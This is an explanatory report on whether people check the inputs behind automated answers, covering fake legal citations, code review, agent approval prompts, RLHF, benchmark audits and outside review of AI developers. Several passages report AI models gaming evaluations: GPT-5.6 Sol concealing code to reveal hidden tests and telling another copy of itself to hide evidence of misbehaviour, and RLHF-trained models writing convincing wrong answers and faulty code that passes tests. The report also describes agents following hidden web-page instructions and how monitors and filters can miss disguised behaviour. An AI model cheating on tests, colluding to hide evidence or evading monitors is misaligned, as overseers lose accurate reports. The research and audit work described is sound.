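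Checking rarely would do little harm if people checked the answers that were wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, people who saw plain answers did not check significantly more often when the model was wrong. With one of the displays that marked the model's uncertainty, participants clicked links in 12 per cent of trials when the model was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The experiment also used participants' own reports of searching the internet, which are weaker evidence than the clicks.

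### Invented court rulings

Unlike an ordinary reader of a chatbot's answer, a lawyer who signs a court filing has a duty to check it. Judge Kevin Castel's June 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in New York, describes two lawyers who failed in that duty. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing the airline. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read none of the rulings it cited. He testified that he had looked it over for flow and large grammatical errors.

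The airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases, and the judge ordered copies. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes, but this only compared two outputs of the same system. The plaintiff's lawyers then filed extracts that ChatGPT had also written. One supposed opinion began as a claim over a death and turned into a complaint about a missed flight, so a careful reader could have rejected it without looking it up.

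Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge Castel's conclusion that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for not checking the authorities they cited and for standing by them after others questioned them. He did not object to lawyers using AI.

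According to Blomfield's *Synthetic Counsel and the Hallucination Defence*, the English High Court's 2025 decision in *Ayinde* requires lawyers to independently verify the authorities they cite, and not knowing a model's limits is no excuse.

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill's legal risk guide. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK.

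These are counts of errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and does not try to track every fake citation. Judges and opponents have probably also become quicker to look for such errors. Nobody can turn the counts into a rate without knowing how many filings used AI, and the counts don't measure how many lawyers opened every case they cited. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a ruling.

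An invented court case is also the easiest error to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, a legal documents company, analyzed 3,609 errors.

| Error | Share | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Looking up its name |
| The case exists but the filing misdescribes it | 26% | Reading the opinion |
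| The quotation is false | 20% | Searching the opinion's text |

Someone who only confirms that each case exists would therefore miss nearly half of the errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a citation is accurate takes much longer than checking that the case exists. UNC Law Library also cites research in which specialist legal tools that retrieve documents before answering still gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time. These tools should invent fewer cases, so a larger share of their errors may be ones that a reviewer can catch only by reading the opinion.

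### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors who ask a language model about a patient already have the patient's history and test results, which are the input. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would use this information to catch wrong advice. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, into two equal groups and gave each doctor six written cases. The doctors could consult conventional references as well as the model's recommendations.

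One group of doctors received AI recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The scores measure performance directly, but not how closely each doctor compared the advice with the case. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better with no advice.

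van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites the trial as a warning to other professions. The same commentary covers AI scribes, which write the clinical note of a consultation. Reviews of these tools found omissions, remarks attributed to the wrong person and subtle inventions, and none of the tools they covered was consistently free of errors. The input here is the conversation itself. A clinician who edits the note can remove a sentence that looks wrong, but needs to remember the conversation, or replay it, to notice that a symptom is missing.

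### What a code reviewer sees

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposal to change a shared program. A reviewer sees the changed lines, a description, and whether automated tests passed. The requirement for the change may be in another system, and most of the surrounding code is not on the screen. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, write that reviewers often lack the reasons for a change and the context needed to judge it. Many teams run the tests before a person looks, so the reviewer starts with a sign that the code works.

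Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of £50 or more. An AI reads this as "over £50" and writes the code, a description saying "adds free delivery over £50", and two tests, for orders of £40 and £60. Both tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly £50 is wrongly charged for delivery. The code, description and tests agree because they share the same misreading, so the reviewer can find the fault only by checking the requirement. Reading the tests would help if the reviewer noticed that neither used £50.

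Reviewers also have less time for each change when AI increases the number of changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company. Its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI in its own labels. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

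| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

*From the company's records, analysed by He and colleagues.*

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and the company handled the extra volume with quick approvals and software.

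The records measure behaviour, but an approval without comment is ambiguous because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong. The records also don't show whether reviewers opened the requirement or the surrounding code. The rates at which programmers later reversed changes or made follow-up fixes stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. The data also come from a single company with unusually generous access to AI tools.

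The number of pull requests an account submits may affect review more than whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review in public AI research projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally. Among accounts that submitted very many pull requests, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The comparison between AI and non-AI code is imprecise because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

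Reviewers' own reports fit the company's records. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with interviews, many participants described AI review as necessary to keep up with the volume. Greater use of AI review was not associated with an end to this difficulty, and the interviews suggested that overloaded reviewers were the ones turning to it. One participant verified an AI comment by following its link to the relevant line of code. That checks whether the comment is right about the code, but someone still needs to check whether the code meets the requirement.

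To measure missed defects, researchers need code whose faults they already know. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted review in which reviewers raised more minor issues but not a larger number of severe ones. This is some reason to doubt that growth in automated review makes up for the loss of human comments.

### Approval prompts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. Many agents ask the user to approve a risky step before they take it. A programming agent might display the command `./cleanup.sh` with buttons for yes and no. The user can see the script's name, but the prompt may leave out what the script contains, which files it will delete, whether those files are backed up, and why the agent proposed running it.

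An agent's inputs include whatever it has read. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to run a script, the agent may follow it, and the approval prompt will look the same as if the user's own request had led to it. The user can check whether the command is plausible for the task, but would have to open the script and the agent's history to check its inputs. Citibank's staff had a similar problem, because the warning on their screen showed that money would leave the bank but not how much.

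Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. The figure is based on users' actions, but it does not show how many read the command before approving it. If nearly all the requests were harmless, approving 93 per cent would be sensible.

The approval rate does not show whether users refuse the right requests, just as the rate at which officials override a machine does not show whether they override it in the right cases. The 70 refusals in every 1,000 prompts could include all the harmful requests or none of them. To find out, someone would have to plant harmful requests or judge past requests.

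Some users also turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Some may have stopped reviewing each command and started monitoring the work as it progressed. Monitoring can show them more of the context than a permission prompt does, but they may interrupt only after the agent has deleted a file.

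### Raters who see only the final answer

People also judge a model's answers while it is being trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they rate or compare answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters see only the final answer, or have no time to check its sources, the model learns to produce whatever answers they accept.

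Suppose raters accept 90 per cent of correct answers, 30 per cent of clumsy wrong ones and 80 per cent of convincing wrong ones. On a question it cannot answer, the model can raise its expected reward from 0.3 to 0.8 by making a wrong answer more convincing, even if it has no intention to deceive. Finding the right answer would add only another 0.1 and may be much harder.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems.

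The programming result directly measures missed defects because the researchers knew which programs were faulty. After training, the model wrote some partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators had devised, and its code was harder to read. On the reading questions, it selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. The models were much weaker than today's and the time limit was tight, so the sizes of these effects may not apply today. Training still creates an incentive for convincing but wrong answers wherever raters reward answers they have not verified.

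Researchers have since looked for ways to help people judge a model that knows more than they do, a field called scalable oversight. In debate, one such method, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which debate helped judges more than hearing from a single AI adviser. But in those studies the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, people usually know that a model is right more often than not, and may defer to it.

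### Research after seeing the answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with a model that was right 75 per cent of the time, and told participants that it was usually but not always correct. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so that few participants could answer from their own knowledge.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned a chatbot before deciding. Their accuracy rose from about 55 per cent to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting the model's original answer. The half who had first read arguments for both answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

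The second experiment gave people access to the inputs. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read the model's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online while recording their screens, and gave final estimates. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model.

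The list did not help. The group with it answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the group without it. Subject experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the suggested points were likely to give a non-expert useful guidance, so a better list might have helped.

After researching the model's answer, participants were more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research did help them somewhat to tell right from wrong. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever participants found support for one of the model's claims, they also became more confident in its conclusion. In one example, the model translated an English sentence into Lojban and explained each part. A participant could confirm the meaning of one word and then trust the whole translation.

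The probabilities are participants' own reports of their confidence, but their accuracy was measured directly. Participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted the model's answer every time. The same pattern held in the later part of the experiment, even with a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers, which resembles an independent check. They scored 73 per cent, about the same as the people who had seen the answers. Two of the ten scored close to 90 per cent, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored below 60. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so these results cannot show that working without the answers is better.

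Hiding the answer from the reviewer may not be enough when the reviewer can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator knows what the model will claim, may have seen it answer thousands of other questions correctly, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

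## Do evaluators of AI models check the runs and the test questions, or only the score?

Evaluators often judge an AI model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a program that marks the answers. The program calculates the share of questions the model passes, so the score is an automated output. Its inputs are the questions, the answer keys or tests that define a correct answer, and the runs. A run is everything the model did while working on a question, and the record of it is called a transcript.

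Someone who sees only the score can check whether it looks plausible compared with other models' scores. That comparison will miss many faults in the inputs, which can raise or lower the score.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The test or key rejects correct answers | Too low | Comparing the test or key with the question |
| The test accepts incomplete answers | Too high | Comparing the test with the question |
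| The model saw the solution during training | Too high | Asking the model to reproduce the solution |
| The model cheated during the run | Too high | Reading the transcript |

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. The model gets the software and a description of what is wrong, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three experts per problem, to remove the faulty ones. Developers then reported scores on it for 18 months.

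By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether limits in the models or faults in the problems caused this slowdown. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

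The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a detail that the description left out. One set of tests loaded a function by the name `get_annotation`, which was not in the description, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single repair, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

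The 59.4 per cent covers only the 138 problems OpenAI examined. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, where overly strict tests would be concentrated, so the rate can't be projected to the other 362. The method was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. The true rate is therefore at least 16.4 per cent, if the engineers were right about the 82. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark on new models, Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

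The problems and their solutions are also public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible as described. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. On a 500-problem benchmark, 31 passes add 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise. OpenAI then had another model question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some problems, and a remembered repair counts as a pass.

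OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. SWE-bench Pro had seen the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rise from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the software, ran the tests and looked at how models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgment from the agents' summaries. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis, so their review was close to an independent check.

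The researcher working from summaries found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). The largest gap was in tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent review. The engineers, who started from the inputs, found more broken tasks, but with five of them to a task they also brought more human attention than one researcher.

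OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real share is higher if the filter missed any broken ones. The engineers received only flagged tasks, so the audit also does not show how often they would have called a sound task broken.

### Wrong answer keys in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of which take a specialist hours or days. The model submits its answer as a short program, and a script compares the result with the stored answer. If the mathematician who wrote the problem got the stored answer wrong, the script will mark a correct answer wrong.

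When the FrontierMath benchmark was launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Unlike OpenAI's selection of difficult problems, a random subsample can be used to estimate the fault rate of the whole set, provided the reviewers recognise the faults.

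In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Those 147 problems, 42 per cent of the original 350, were identified after 19 months of published scores.

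Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 5 and 42 per cent. If 42 per cent of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 50 should contain about 21 faulty ones, not two or three. The second reviewers in 2024 probably missed many errors, which can happen when a reviewer finds the author's solution convincing and does not work the problem from scratch. Epoch also added problems after 2024, and these may have had more errors.

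| Benchmark | Scores in use before the audit | What the audit covered | Found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | 138 of 500 problems, those that o3 often failed | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | At least 8 months | 286 of 731 tasks, flagged by a filter | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |
| FrontierMath | 19 months | The whole set, by AI and then by people | 42% of the 350 |

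Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores were higher across the board on the corrected version, though the models ranked in a similar order. A wrong answer key can lower every strong model's score at once, so a faulty benchmark may still show which of two models is better. But it is a poor guide to how much mathematics either can do, and developers use such measures of absolute ability in safety decisions.

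Outsiders also have to trust that models did not train on the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns 300 of its questions. Besiroglu and colleagues state that OpenAI can see all 300 questions and most of their solutions, but that Epoch planned to withhold 50 randomly chosen solutions. If an OpenAI model scored much better on the questions whose solutions OpenAI has than on those 50, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the model had trained on the answers.

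### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sound questions and answer keys don't make a score reliable if the model reaches the answers by a forbidden method. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

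METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

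Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. The marking program reports seven passes, without separating the honest ones from the cheated ones. Someone who reads the transcripts can tell them apart, but still has to decide how to treat the cheated passes.

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
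|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 4 of 7 (57%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The 50 per cent mark lies between the first two rates. In the example, the model's horizon is therefore either below eight hours or above it, depending on the treatment. The distance can be large if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success at length t are

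odds = (h ÷ t)^0.5,

where h is the time horizon. With t at eight hours, the three success rates give horizons of about 3.6, 14 and 44 hours. METR estimates the horizon from tasks of many lengths, so this shows only how a change from 40 to 70 per cent can multiply the horizon by twelve.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why that estimate's interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

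The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR's reviewers found, because any they missed counts as an honest success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The trend is a plausibility check, and the scores are the developer's reported results. METR's experience with this model gives some reason to want the transcripts behind those scores.

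Evaluators can also block some forms of cheating beforehand. When Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes the part of the software's version history that contains the human-written fix. This works for forms of cheating that the evaluator has thought of.

### What outside reviewers of safety claims can see

Developers also publish reports arguing that their models are safe enough to use. Most readers see only the developer's account of the evidence, sometimes with passages blacked out. A few outside organisations see more, and METR's 2026 reviews show how much access can vary.

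| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | What it depended on the company for |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | The choice of evidence and the analysis |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning and its runs on METR's tasks | Accounts of incidents inside OpenAI, and permission to publish |
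| Frontier Risk Report on four developers | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Permission to publish the non-public evidence |

Anthropic's sabotage report assesses the risk that its model will secretly undermine the work it is given. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve it in places. Reviewers with the unredacted text, unlike public readers, can judge whether the redacted passages support the conclusion, but they are still checking a case that the developer built.

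An expert can raise some objections to a report after reading only the public version. METR (2026) raised two such objections in its review of another Anthropic report, on the risk from models that automate AI research. It pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

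METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol itself. It could run its own tasks and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also shared incidents from its internal use of the model, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents. It would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testing a model before release cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

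OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public material, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no control over the rest of the text.

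Even a complete set of a company's alerts can mislead a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a fault that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. A setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so the list of flagged chats would have included none from these platforms, whether or not anyone had asked a dangerous question. A reviewer would have needed the raw transcripts to find out.

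Outside review also depends on someone asking for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not done so, and recommends that it request one next time. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that in September Anthropic repeated a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'. That access would let them choose which records to open.

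### Measures that a developer's own models rate

Some measures of AI progress use a model as the grader. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. Raj describes the scale in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that 26 per cent of its AI research was at that level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

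The inputs are internal work records, including messages on the company's Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic cautions in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings.

If an engineer planned an experiment in conversation and Claude then carried it out, the messages may not show the planning. The rater could then put the task at AL4 when it should be AL3, where the AI works under close human direction. A human rater with the same messages could make the same mistake, and only the engineer could correct it. A model might also consistently rate work by similar models too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the published percentage. A steady bias would distort the 26 per cent figure more than the rise from under 1 per cent, as long as the rater and the way staff keep records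 stayed the same from February to August.

Anthropic could test the ratings by drawing a random sample of tasks, asking the staff who did them to rate each one without seeing the model's answer, and publishing how often their ratings match the existing ones. An outside evaluator would be better suited to draw the sample.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, made the measurements and published the result. The measurements could still be accurate, but outsiders can check only the published result.

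### When a sample or a filter is enough

Evaluators cannot read every transcript. Raj reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, and analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. An automated monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about 1 in 47,000. A second system examines the work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of these. At ten minutes per transcript, reading all the flagged ones would take more than 400 full-time staff.

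Checking questions also takes a lot of work. The SWE-bench Verified audit assigned six engineers to each problem, so covering little more than a quarter of the set took at least 828 reviews. Automated screening has made it easier to check more questions. In 2026, the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found faults that expert mathematicians had missed in 2024, and OpenAI considers benchmark faults easier to detect now than a short time ago.

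A modest random sample is usually enough to check for common faults. If a reviewer reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no cheating, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Three hundred clean transcripts put it below 1 per cent, which is good enough for a benchmark score that doesn't need to be exact to the last decimal place. To show that an event is rarer than 1 in 47,000, the reviewer would have to read about 141,000 transcripts and find no cases.

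Evaluators therefore need a filter to find rare events, and they have to check it for both false alarms and misses. Reading the cases it flagged shows how many were false alarms. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any task the filter had flagged, so the filter raised few false alarms. To find out what a filter missed, somebody has to read a random sample of what it passed or give it runs known to contain cheating.

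Testing a filter on planted cheats may make it look better than it is. If someone writes 100 obvious cheats and the filter catches 98, the result doesn't show how well it would catch a model that tries to hide what it did, which is harder. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment. Anthropic's contractor platforms also have a simpler check, in which a known dangerous request is sent through each platform from time to time to see whether it appears in the log.

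## Which procedures get the inputs checked?

Telling reviewers to check the inputs is easy, but it was not enough for the Berlin students or the medical students, and experiencing a failure of the aid helped only in a limited way. Other remedies make checking easier, show reviewers the machine's answer later, or give the check to someone else.

### Making an answer cheaper to verify

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explains it by comparing the effort of a reviewer's options. A reviewer can do the task alone, verify the machine's answer, or accept the answer without checking it. Accepting takes no effort, so people will often choose it if verifying takes as long as doing the task. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes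 verifying much easier.

In five studies, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Comparing the path with the walls is an input check, and it is quick because the path lies on top of the input.

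| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Drew the path on a small or medium maze | No clear effect |
| Drew the path on a large maze | Lower |
| Wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right") | About the same as with no explanation |
| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall | Zero, among 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Lower |

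*Results from Vasconcelos and colleagues. Each row compares the change with a bare suggestion, except the last, which compares the two bonuses.*

Whether the same explanation helped therefore depended on how hard the maze was and how easily people could read the path. But the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion had a visible fault, such as a path that crossed a wall. When a summary leaves out a clause, the summary itself doesn't show the omission. The effect of money may also depend on the task. Anyone can follow a path through a maze with some effort, but few people can check a Lojban translation, and a $15 bonus did not help Recchia and colleagues' participants do better than the model they were checking.

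*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument from published research. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think this matters more than whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached the answer. Most explanations that researchers have tested show which facts weighed most in the AI's decision. A judge may learn from one that a defendant's age raised the predicted risk of reoffending, but cannot tell from this whether the prediction is right.

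Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24 it did not, and only three of those teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. Even in those three, showing the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation worked as well. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public when they did.

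They also show that an explanation can let people verify one claim but not another. A path drawn to an exit proves that the exit can be reached. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended one proves little, and they expect that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three. Similarly, a hiring manager can confirm from a CV that the top-ranked applicant has a degree, but not that she is the best of ten applicants.

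Later work on language models gives less reason to expect that explanations will improve by themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Simple accuracy is a poor measure, because a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time is also right 90 per cent of the time. The paper therefore sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is correct and whether a rater could judge it correctly without the reasoning. A rater's score is their average accuracy across the four groups after seeing the reasoning, so accepting every answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

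In a small test, 19 students judged answers to mathematics problems. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the reasoning. For the larger tests, the researchers used other AI models as raters, which agreed with the students only moderately. With these raters, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch.

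Two methods helped, and both added information. For mathematics, a model compared its reasoning with other attempts at the same problem. For factual questions, the researchers supplied the results of an outside fact-check. Rewriting the reasoning in another style, or having it express the right degree of confidence, did not help. This fits Romeo and Conti's review, which found that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but often do not make their decisions more accurate.

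### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's has to open the case file to reach one. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing. Some versions only make the user wait before an explanation appears, which gives them time to look at the inputs but no particular reason to.

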